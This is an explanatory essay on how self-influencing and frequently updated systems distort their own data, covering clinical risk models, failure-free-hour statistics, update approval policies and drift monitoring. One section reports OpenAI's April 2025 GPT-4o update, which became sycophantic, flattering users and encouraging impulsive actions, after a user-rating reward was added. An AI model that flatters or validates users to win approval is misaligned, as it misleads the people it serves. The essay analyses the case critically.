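Such a large loss from so few prevented deaths is surprising. If one patient in ten dies, preventing 5 per cent of the deaths that the model catches changes fewer than one record in 200. Part of the loss may come from another assumption, that doctors neglect some patients because the model has cleared them. To represent this, the team also changed 1 per cent of the correctly cleared patients from survivors to deaths. If the model still has to catch 90 per cent of all deaths, a few deaths among patients who look healthy can force its threshold far down, and the model then raises alarms for many more survivors.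 The simulation is good evidence that small feedback effects can matter, but the size of the loss depends on guesses about how doctors behave.

Vaid and colleagues also found that one model can spoil the data for another. In their simulation, a mortality model built after hospitals had used a kidney-injury model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity, because preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. Diethe, Borchert and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning in Practice*, describe similar "hidden feedback loops" in commercial software, where one model's output becomes another's input. A team that validates each model separately would miss these loops.

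### When success looks like failure

Even without retraining, feedback distorts the figures that operators use to monitor a system. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients and gives each a 40 per cent chance of dying. The invented cases below show how that prediction would look afterwards.

| What happens | Deaths | The prediction looks |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 40 per cent and doctors ignore the alert | 400 | accurate |
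| The risk is 40 per cent and treatment prevents half the deaths | 200 | twice too high |
| The risk is 40 per cent and treatment has no effect | 400 | accurate |
| The risk is 20 per cent, but doctors withhold care and deaths double | 400 | accurate |

An accurate prediction can look wrong if it leads doctors to prevent the predicted outcome, but it still looks right if the alert doesn't help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem. A model may predict that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors give fluids and a steroid in time, the drop never comes, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

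Their opposite example concerns ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to anyone with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. The model estimates a 9 per cent chance for a patient whose lungs fail after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital refuses the machine and the patient dies. After several such deaths, retraining lowers the estimate to zero. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save these patients, but the hospital will never find out because none of them receives it.

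Real monitoring data are hard to interpret for this reason. *From model failure to system harm* reports that the share of correct alerts fell over time for a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally. That fall alone could mean that the model was getting worse or that it was helping doctors prevent what it predicted. A statistical alarm on the same figures could detect the fall without identifying its cause.

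### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People's approval can also feed back into training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of what went wrong.

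OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their answers. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model further toward agreeing with users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

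Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard behavioural tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

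The A/B test could not have been a strong check on this fault, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause it. A model that had learned to please users would do well on those ratings. Flattery that is pleasant in one conversation may also be harmful over many. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

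OpenAI wrote its account within a week of the withdrawal and did not measure how much each change contributed, so the role of the ratings is plausible but unproven. The case also covers only one feedback cycle, in which people approved the release and could reverse it because the earlier version was still available. An AI agent that saves its own answers and consults them later could repeat the cycle many times before anyone checked. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when A/B results are good.

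### Holdouts, switchbacks and causal estimates

The most direct remedy is to keep the system from influencing part of the population. A hospital picks some patients at random as a holdout set and does not show doctors their risk scores, though these patients can still receive the same treatments. It then trains each new version only on data from these patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that the new score then predicts risk under ordinary care, which a doctor needs to know when deciding on extra treatment. Comparing the holdout patients with the others also shows whether the score helps patients, as a clinical trial would.

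The patients in the holdout set bear the cost, because they lose any benefit of the score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) treats the size of the set as a trade-off, since too small a set produces a poor score for everyone else. Suppose that each of the n patients in the set loses a benefit b, and each of the other N − n patients loses c/n because the score is imperfect. The total loss is smallest at

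n = √(cN/b)

If c is 100 times b, a service with 100,000 patients should hold out about 3,200 of them, or 3 per cent. A service with 1,000 patients should hold out about 320, nearly a third, which few ethics committees would accept. Small hospitals may have to share a holdout set. They cannot replace it with patients who were scored but not treated, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

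Doctors may also apply what they learned from the scores to patients whose scores they can't see. Assigning whole hospital units or teams at random to work with or without the model makes this less likely. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest such trials for a different reason, to isolate the model's effect on doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes. The trials are often expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. If a system retrains every month, the results would describe a version that is no longer in use.

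In a switchback experiment, the operator turns the system on and off for the whole site in randomly chosen periods and compares the results. This suits services such as ride-hailing, where one customer's booking affects the cars available to the next, so a holdout set of customers would not be independent. It works badly when the system's effects last. If the system is on this week and off the next, patients it helped this week may still be healthier during the off period, and the comparison will understate the benefit. Longer gaps between periods reduce the problem but make the experiment slower. Neither randomisation nor switching corrects a poor measure of success, as OpenAI's A/B test showed.

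If an experiment is impossible, analysts can estimate what would have happened without the system. One method gives extra weight to the rarer cases. Suppose doctors treat 80 per cent of similar patients after an alert. The untreated 20 per cent must represent the whole group, so the analyst counts each of them five times. The estimate is right only if the records include everything relevant that influenced the doctors' choice, which is hard to establish.

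The hospital also has to record which predictions its staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues think this may be necessary to keep such models usable, but in their simulation, adding that information to the training data or dropping the affected patients did not restore the lost specificity. Weighting also becomes less reliable the more closely staff follow the system. If they treat 99 per cent of the patients it flags, each untreated patient counts a hundred times. If they treat all of them, the records contain no untreated patients to use in estimating the risk without treatment.

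## How much failure-free operation counts as proof, and does it survive an update?

Some failures, such as aircraft crashes, are easy to count even when a system influences its own data, because nobody has to estimate what the record would have looked like without the system's predictions. Makers of dangerous systems therefore often cite hours of operation without a failure as evidence of safety. Simple statistics show how much such a record proves if the system stays the same, but after an update the record describes a version that users no longer have.

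### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If λ were 3/n, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. After n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. "95 per cent" means that a system with a rate above the limit would run that long without failing less than 5 per cent of the time.

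Supporting a claim of at most one failure per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without a failure. One unit would take 342 years to accumulate them, and 1,000 units would take about four months. If one failure occurs along the way, the total required rises to 4.7 million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the system's record with the observer's prior beliefs. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000.

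### Rates too low to test

A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take 1.1 million years on average to appear when testing one unit, and 114 years when testing 10,000.

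Littlewood and Strigini also examined reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults and extrapolate the trend. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. These models usually assume that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini object that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible harm from a bad repair is "unbounded". They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time.

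In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini stood by their argument but denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so confidence depended more on whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results was correct.

The best-known application is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

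In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The time does depend on the size of the fleet, but a fleet that large would normally mean that the cars were already on sale, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what makers could prove before then. The software would also have to stay the same for all 14 years.

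Strigini, in a message Jones quotes, accepts that assuming an unchanging car in an unchanging environment is "normally wrong". He defends the calculation as a test of the best case. If the evidence would be too weak even with nothing changing, the claim is certainly too strong. That is a good reason to use the calculation as a check on overconfidence, but it doesn't help a maker support a claim about a system that does change.

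### A fleet that updates every week

Suppose a maker has 1,000 units in continuous use and sends them all a newly trained version every week. Each version runs for a total of 168,000 hours. If no unit fails, the limit for that version is about 1.8 failures per 100,000 hours, which is 18 times too high to support a claim of one failure per million hours.

After a year without failures, the fleet has run for 8.7 million hours, and 3/n gives an upper limit of 0.34 failures per million hours. That limit applies only to the average rate across the year's 52 versions. When the rate varies, the chance of a failure-free record is e^(−S), where S is the expected number of failures over the whole period. The failure-free year is evidence that S is below about 3, but nearly all of those expected failures could come from the latest version. Its rate could then be as high as 18 per million hours, the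 same limit as after a single failure-free week.

If each unit learns separately, the maker has 1,000 different systems, and each gathers only 168 hours a week. The upper limit on any one unit's failure rate is then 1.8 failures per 100 hours. The combined record still limits the average failure rate across the fleet, which may be enough for an insurer but not for the owner of the worst unit.

Adding up hours across a fleet can also hide faults that take time to develop. The 168,000 hours amount to 19 years, but no unit has run a given version for more than a week. The drifting controller described earlier became unstable after about 36 hours. If a thousand such controllers started together, they would log a total of 35,000 failure-free hours and then all become unstable about an hour later. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure changes during operation, testers have to examine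 the system in the states typical of each moment. They thought this was unrealistic because testing was already infeasible with a constant chance of failure.

### What could link one version to the next?

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 avoids the problem by accepting past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this may be too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record should still count as some evidence. How much depends on what the maker can assume about the change. The table shows the results for the weekly fleet after a year without failures if each of three assumptions were true.

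| Assumption | Evidence that counts | Limit for the current version, per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | the current week | 18 |
| No version is worse than the one before | the whole year | 0.34 |
| The failure rate rises by at most 0.1 per million hours each week | about the last 19 weeks | 1.9 |
| Only one part of the system changes | the current week | 18 |

### "The new version is no worse"

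A maker can rarely be certain that an update does no harm. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much a small doubt matters. They consider systems that act only on demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Suppose the old system fails on a known share p of demands, and the assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse. Before any test of the new system, its expected probability of failure could be as high as

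1 − (1 − p)c

If p is 0.0001 and c is 99 per cent, the formula gives about 0.0101, a hundred times the old figure. This assumes the worst case, that a new system worse than the old one fails every time. To keep the result within about twice the old figure, c would have to be 99.99 per cent.

A short test of the new version reduces this worst case, because a version that failed often would soon fail in the test. An earlier formula that Littlewood and colleagues restate implies that 100 demands without a failure reduce it from 0.0101 to about 0.00014. However long the test runs, the worst case cannot fall below 0.0001, because the new version may be exactly as good as the old one. A modest test combined with a well-founded belief that an update does no harm is therefore very useful.

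Justifying the 99 per cent is harder. Salako and colleagues describe several possible grounds, such as a repair that removes known faults or an added safety monitor that can only make the system act more cautiously. Ordinary retraining fits neither case because it may change the answers to many inputs at once.

The maker could instead appeal to its own history of good updates. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this: after n successes in n attempts, with no prior knowledge, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A year of harmless weekly updates gives 98 per cent, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 190 years. The maker would also need to know that each past update was no worse than the version it replaced, which requires an acceptance test for every update, not just an absence of accidents.

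Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using beliefs about the old system as the starting point for assessing the new one. Even if the new system is certainly better, this can make an assessor too optimistic after testing. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that the old system failed once in 10,000 demands and a 10 per cent chance that it failed once in 10, and that the improvement changed only the higher rate, reducing it to once in 1,000. A test of 1,000 demands would almost certainly reveal a failure rate of one in 10 but could easily miss a rate of one in 1,000. If the test produces no failures, starting from the old beliefs gives an expected failure probability of 0.0001, while the correct figure is about 0.00014.

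### "The failure rate changes slowly"

A limit on how fast the failure rate can rise makes recent evidence useful. Let the fleet log H hours a week, and suppose the rate can rise by at most d per week. If the rate is now λ, it was at least λ − d a week ago, at least λ − 2d the week before, and so on back to zero. Over that period the expected number of failures is at least about Hλ²/(2d). A clean record limits this number to 3, so

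λ ≤ √(6d/H)

For the weekly fleet, with d at 0.1 per million hours, the limit is 1.9 failures per million hours. Evidence more than about 19 weeks old adds nothing. To lower the limit to one failure per million hours, the maker would need to justify a d of 0.028 per million hours and have about 36 weeks without a failure.

A value for d is hard to obtain. The maker can restrict how far the system's weights move in a week, but a small movement may push many decisions across a threshold. Littlewood and Strigini say that continuity assumptions cannot be used to validate software, because digital systems can respond to similar inputs in very different ways. In the drift example, the gain rose slowly but the failure came suddenly. The fleet's record cannot supply a value either, since showing that even a constant failure rate was below 0.1 per million hours would take 30 million failure-free hours.

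### "Most of the system is unchanged"

The limit on the failure rate is the same even if an update affects only a small part of the system. Suppose the new part is in use 2 per cent of the time. In its first week it runs for only 3,360 of the fleet's 168,000 hours, so the limit on its failure rate while in use is about 890 per million hours. Two per cent of that is 18 per million hours of fleet operation. The long record of the other parts doesn't lower this figure, because it contains no information about the new part.

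Testing the new part separately could help. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers in other fields improve a product step by step, replacing weak parts with ones that did better in tests. They warn that even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the strain to another that was not built for it. In some large programs, after many repairs, the next one is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They would trust a better part to improve the whole product only if the parts interact in simple ways that engineers understand well, for example because they run on separate computers.

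A network that adjusts all its weights may have no part that stays the same through an update. A locked safety monitor outside the network can keep building a failure-free record while the learner changes. However, that record covers only the situations that earlier versions of the learner led to, and a new version may create others.

### Extending use in stages

A maker can limit the risk from weak evidence by starting with a small fleet and expanding it as failure-free hours accumulate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini gave this practice a mathematical basis in 2022 under the name "confidence bootstrapping". According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the method calculates a cautious minimum for the chance of operating without failure for a specified future period, and raises that minimum as safe operation continues.

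Suppose, for example, that engineers are 90 per cent sure that a car's software has no dangerous fault, and assume nothing about how often such a fault would cause a failure. The chance that the first 100,000 hours will be failure-free is then at least 90 per cent. If they are, the chance that the next 100,000 will be too is at least 97.4 per cent, because a fault likely to cause a failure in the second period would probably have caused one in the first. An observer with no prior knowledge would put the chance for the second period at only 50 per cent.

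Most of the assurance comes from the initial 90 per cent, which has to rest on the design and tests before release. If the maker updates the software, the minimum goes back to whatever confidence the engineers have in the new version before anyone uses it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have extended the approach to cars that change, but they too assume that the change is an improvement.

### What recent certification proposals assume

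Newer statistical methods make better use of limited evidence, but most still assume the system doesn't change. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation. They model failures as a Bernoulli process, in which every use has the same, independent chance of failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets assessors include their doubts about such assumptions in the calculation, but they still have to decide how strong those doubts should be.

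*CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of driving situation. If a car starts to drive more at night, its maker can give the night-time figure more weight. But retraining may change the failure probability in every situation, in which case the old figures no longer apply.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate for neural networks. A regulator sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations the certificate must cover. A program then feeds the network randomly altered inputs and calculates an upper limit on its failure probability. The network needs a new certificate whenever its maker "materially" updates it. Levy and Perl argue that recertification is practical because the test is automatic and doesn't require access to the network's internals. They leave repeated certification over a series of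 updates to future work.

This is a reasonable answer for a product with distinct versions, because a computer can test images much faster than cars can gather miles, but someone has to decide which updates are material.

The amount of testing required is also a problem. Their example is an emergency braking system with a target of one failure per billion hours. They say that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, gives the number of samples needed, but they don't calculate it. An error margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence would require about 2.3 billion billion images. At a million images a second, testing each version would take about 73,000 years.

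Simply counting failures is more efficient, because 4.6 billion images read without error would support a limit of one error per billion images. But a camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every misread image counted as a failure, the hourly target would require about 170 trillion images read without error. At the same testing speed, that would take roughly five years per version.

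## Can a changing system be tested again and again without errors adding up?

Since an update weakens the evidence from past operation, a maker may decide to test every new version before release, but small errors can still add up over a series of tests. If a maker releases an update every month, and each test allows a loss of up to one percentage point of accuracy from the version before, the product may lose twelve points in a year without ever failing a test. A test can also pass a poor update by chance, and this becomes more likely to happen at least once as such updates are tested. If twelve updates are all too poor to release, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent.

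### Bio-creep

The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss that a test permits. Tests need one because no finite amount of data can show that two versions are exactly equal, and because a small loss on one measure may be worth a gain on another. In drug research, repeatedly comparing each new drug with the last one approved can lead to steadily worse drugs, a problem researchers call bio-creep.

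Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for a diagnostic program. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. They compared several approval policies:

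- Baseline compares each update with the original version.
- Reset compares each update with the version now in use.
- BAC and BABR compare each update with every version approved so far, and also limit the number of wrong approvals.

The table shows the average number of versions approved, including the original, and the sensitivity of the last approved version. In one simulation, the proposed updates slowly got worse. In the other, they improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better.

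| Policy | Worsening: versions approved | Worsening: final sensitivity | Alternating: versions approved | Alternating: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 1.0 | 78.8% | 1.0 | 69.7% |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Reset | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| BAC | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 1.9 | 77.7% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

Each worsening update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating between the two. Any one of these updates was acceptable, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under Reset, sensitivity therefore fell by about 7 points and specificity by almost as much.

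Baseline prevented most of that loss but did badly when the updates alternated. The program soon became much better than the original, so it could lose much of what it had gained and still pass a comparison with the original.

BAC and BABR avoid both problems by comparing each update with every previously approved version. If every test were correct, no version could be more than one margin below the best earlier version on either measure. In the monthly example, the product could lose at most one point in total instead of twelve.

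### Spending an error allowance

Tests sometimes give wrong results, so BAC (short for "bad approval count") limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of time. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any 15 rounds. Each test uses up part of this 0.2, and the maker gets that part back once the test is old enough to drop out of the window. A maker that proposed an update every round and divided the 0.2 evenly would have to test each update at an error rate of about 1.3 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

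A stricter error rate for the test requires more data. Suppose the old and updated versions are equally accurate, but in 5 per cent of cases one is right and the other is wrong. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the update lowers accuracy by no more than one percentage point, the maker needs about 3,100 cases if the test's error rate is 5 per cent and about 4,700 if it is 1.3 per cent.

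Comparing an update with many older versions does not use up extra error allowance. The maker runs the comparisons in order from the oldest version and stops at the first failure. A bad update can be approved only if it passes the comparison with the first version against which it is unacceptable, and the chance of that is at most the error rate of a single test.

BABR also increases the allowance when an update is shown to be better than the last proven improvement. Only proven improvements count, because otherwise a maker could gain allowance by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

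Limiting errors delays good updates as well as bad ones. In a simulation where every update improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3 per cent under BAC, 75.7 under BABR and 77.1 under Reset, compared with 79.0 per cent if the maker released every update untested.

The limit also applies only within each window. An allowance of 0.2 per 15 rounds still permits an average of two bad approvals in 150 rounds. If the window were infinitely long, the maker would never get any allowance back and would eventually be unable to approve anything. Feng and colleagues conclude that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing average performance. They suggest that a fully automatic policy may therefore not be the answer, and that experts could, for example, carry out a full review every couple of years while an automatic policy handles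 the updates in between.

### When the population shifts

BAC and BABR assume that the population stays the same, or at least that a version that is better now will still be better later. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the original version without updates. Part of that gap depended on when the simulation stopped, but the updates also lowered average sensitivity over the whole run, which was 68.7 per cent with them and 71.2 per cent without.

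In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) limits the average loss rather than the number of bad approvals. The program may abstain from making a prediction and leave the decision to a doctor, which counts as a fixed loss of δ. The method aims to keep the expected average loss over the horizon at or below δ + ε, where ε is a margin set in advance, however the maker chooses its updates.

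The method runs several approval strategies side by side. One always abstains, another accepts every update, and the others test updates with varying strictness. After each period, the method multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), then rescales the weights so they add up to one. In the simulations λ was about 1.6, so if one strategy's loss was 0.1 higher than another's in one period, its weight fell by 15 per cent relative to the other's.

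The proof assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that every period supplies a fresh random sample of cases with their true outcomes. The population may shift, even in response to the program's own predictions, but no version's expected loss may rise more than a known amount V above its recent average. Past data cannot establish V, just as they cannot establish the variation budget for online learning.

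The guarantee is also fairly weak. With ten strategies, 50 periods and a loss of 0.15 for abstaining, the best limit on the loss from an older theorem is 0.30. Feng's theorem gives the same limit with a learning rate nearly three times as high, so good updates gain weight sooner. But a hospital that switched the program off would lose only 0.15. The guarantee limits the damage the program can do, so experiments have to show that the method is worth using.

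In four simulations, a version of Feng's method with 12 strategies did about as well as the best fixed strategy or better. Feng also tested the method on records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019, using a program that predicted deaths in hospital. Without updates, the program's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Accepting every quarterly update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and Feng's method came close, at about 0.08. These records are a poor test of sudden shifts, because the database blurs dates by up to a year to protect patients' privacy.

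### Reusing the same test data

All these calculations assume that the test data played no part in choosing the update. If a maker reuses the same test cases and adjusts each new version after seeing the results, the program will gradually be fitted to chance features of that test set. Makers are tempted to reuse test cases because cases with known outcomes are expensive.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no program could expect to label more than 50 per cent of new cases correctly. They then kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a program. It scored over 63 per cent on the same test set.

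By chance, the 500 selected attributes had an average correlation of about 0.015 with the test labels. One correlation of that size is negligible, but together they shift the program's total by about a third of a standard deviation towards the right answer, which is enough to raise its score from 50 to 63 per cent.

Reusing test data can let harmful changes through even when the developer is told only "pass" or "fail" and never sees the scores. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a program that was already perfect for its task, using the same 100 test cases each time. When a change passed, the developer went further in the same direction. With an ordinary test at a 10 per cent error rate, at least one harmful change passed in 75 per cent of the runs. Performance was measured by AUC,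 the chance that the program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. According to the tests, AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025.

The simplest remedy is to collect fresh test data for every update. Dwork and colleagues instead propose a reusable holdout, which the analyst can query only through a program. If a model's test score is close to its training score, the program reports only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, but the number of bad models the method can handle grows only with the square of that size, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out.

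For a maker with few updates, the proof requires far more data than using a fresh test set for each update. To measure twelve updates to within 5 points with 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 4.2 million test cases, even with a budget of one. By Hoeffding's inequality, twelve fresh test sets would require about 15,000 cases in total. On these figures, reuse saves data only after about 3,000 tests. Reuse may work with much less data in practice. Dwork and colleagues prevented overfitting in their random-label experiment with 10,000 test cases, using settings that the proof does not cover.

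Feng and colleagues designed their methods for smaller test sets. The developer learns only whether each update passed, which limits the number of possible histories of passes and failures. Fifteen updates give 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible tests. Dividing a 10 per cent error allowance equally among them would leave each test about 0.0003 per cent, too little for most good updates to pass. But when an update passes, the developer can safely transfer its share of the allowance to later tests. The methods can also use the similarity between successive versions, and for one of them the developer describes a likely series of updates in advance.

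In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 mostly good updates, equal division led to two approved updates on average. Transferring the allowance raised this to 4.5, and adding the planned series raised it to 5.5. Final AUC was 0.80 with the planned series and 0.75 with equal division. The methods ranked in the same order on hospital data, with smaller differences.

Even a carefully reused test set becomes outdated. It measures how a new version would have performed on the population its cases came from, so a system that has to follow a changing population still needs fresh data.

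### Monitoring without an end date

To catch a drop in performance early, the operator of a released system may check it after every new batch of results. Each check with an ordinary 5 per cent test adds another chance of a false alarm. Because the checks share data, the errors add up more slowly than in independent tests, but they still add up. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent after ten equal batches and about 32 per cent after 50. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain. Dividing the error allowance among the checks would prevent this build-up, but *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that it also makes the test much less sensitive.

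An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often and however long the operator looks. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the system is working properly. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and chooses bets that do not make money on average if the claim is true. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, then says

P(the bettor's money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If the bettor starts with 1 unit and stops on reaching 20, the average result still cannot exceed 1 unit, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

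Suppose a 10 per cent error rate is acceptable and the operator fears a rise to 15 per cent. The operator starts with 1 unit of money and, after each case, multiplies it by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 if the system was wrong, or by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 if it was right. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the bets are fair. The operator raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 units, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent.

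If the true error rate is 15 per cent from the start, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.0122 per case, so it takes about 245 cases to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. The table gives approximate delays for other limits on false alarms.

| Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Money needed | Cases until alarm at 15% errors | Cases until alarm at 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 245 | 85 |
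| 1% | 100 | 376 | 130 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 565 | 195 |

Making false alarms fifty times rarer little more than doubles the delay. A larger rise in errors is quicker to detect, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its method also falls as the rise in loss grows. But small rises may go undetected, because with these bets the money tends to shrink if the error rate stays below about 12.4 per cent. An operator who cares about a rise to 12 per cent therefore needs different bets.

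### How a good record delays the alarm

A long period of good performance also makes the betting test slower to detect a later rise in errors. While errors stay at 10 per cent, the money tends to shrink, typically to about 0.00002 units after 1,000 cases. If the error rate then rises to 15 per cent, the alarm takes about 1,140 further cases instead of 245.

One remedy is to start a new test after every case and raise the alarm when any test reaches its limit. The detection delay then no longer depends on how long the system performed well, but the operator loses the lifetime limit on false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α cases. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 cases requires a limit of 10,000 units for each test. At an error rate of 15 per cent, the delay is then about 750 cases. An operator who monitors a system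 indefinitely therefore has to choose between occasional false alarms and slower detection after a long good record.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm during the system's lifetime. It calculates an upper limit on the system's loss before release and a lower limit on its average loss since release. The operator raises the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The method works for any pattern of drift, as long as losses have a known maximum and the cases are independent.

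The method also ignores harmless changes in the data, which would set off an alarm designed to detect any change. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and set a tolerance of 10 points. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised the alarm, though people would probably find this change the least troublesome.

The drawback is that the average includes every result since release. Suppose a system's error rate is 10 per cent for the first year and 20 per cent afterwards, and the tolerated increase is 5 points. The average does not pass 15 per cent until the end of the second year, so even a perfect monitor of that average would be a year late. An operator can restart the average at intervals, but each restart needs its own share of the test's error allowance.

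### Monitoring with few true outcomes

Betting tests and running averages both need the correct answer for each case they use. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true answers with many supplied by a second AI model. They estimate the loss in each period as

loss on many cases, judged by the second model + (true loss − loss judged by the second model) on a few cases

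The correction in brackets removes the second model's bias on average, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor. A better second model makes the estimate less noisy, so the alarm comes sooner.

Their experiments used one true answer and 15 answers from the second model at each step. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the average loss passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the true answers, raised it at about step 800. A method that Schirmer and colleagues published in 2025 uses no true answers. It did not raise the alarm during the test, and it also needs assumptions about the second model's errors.

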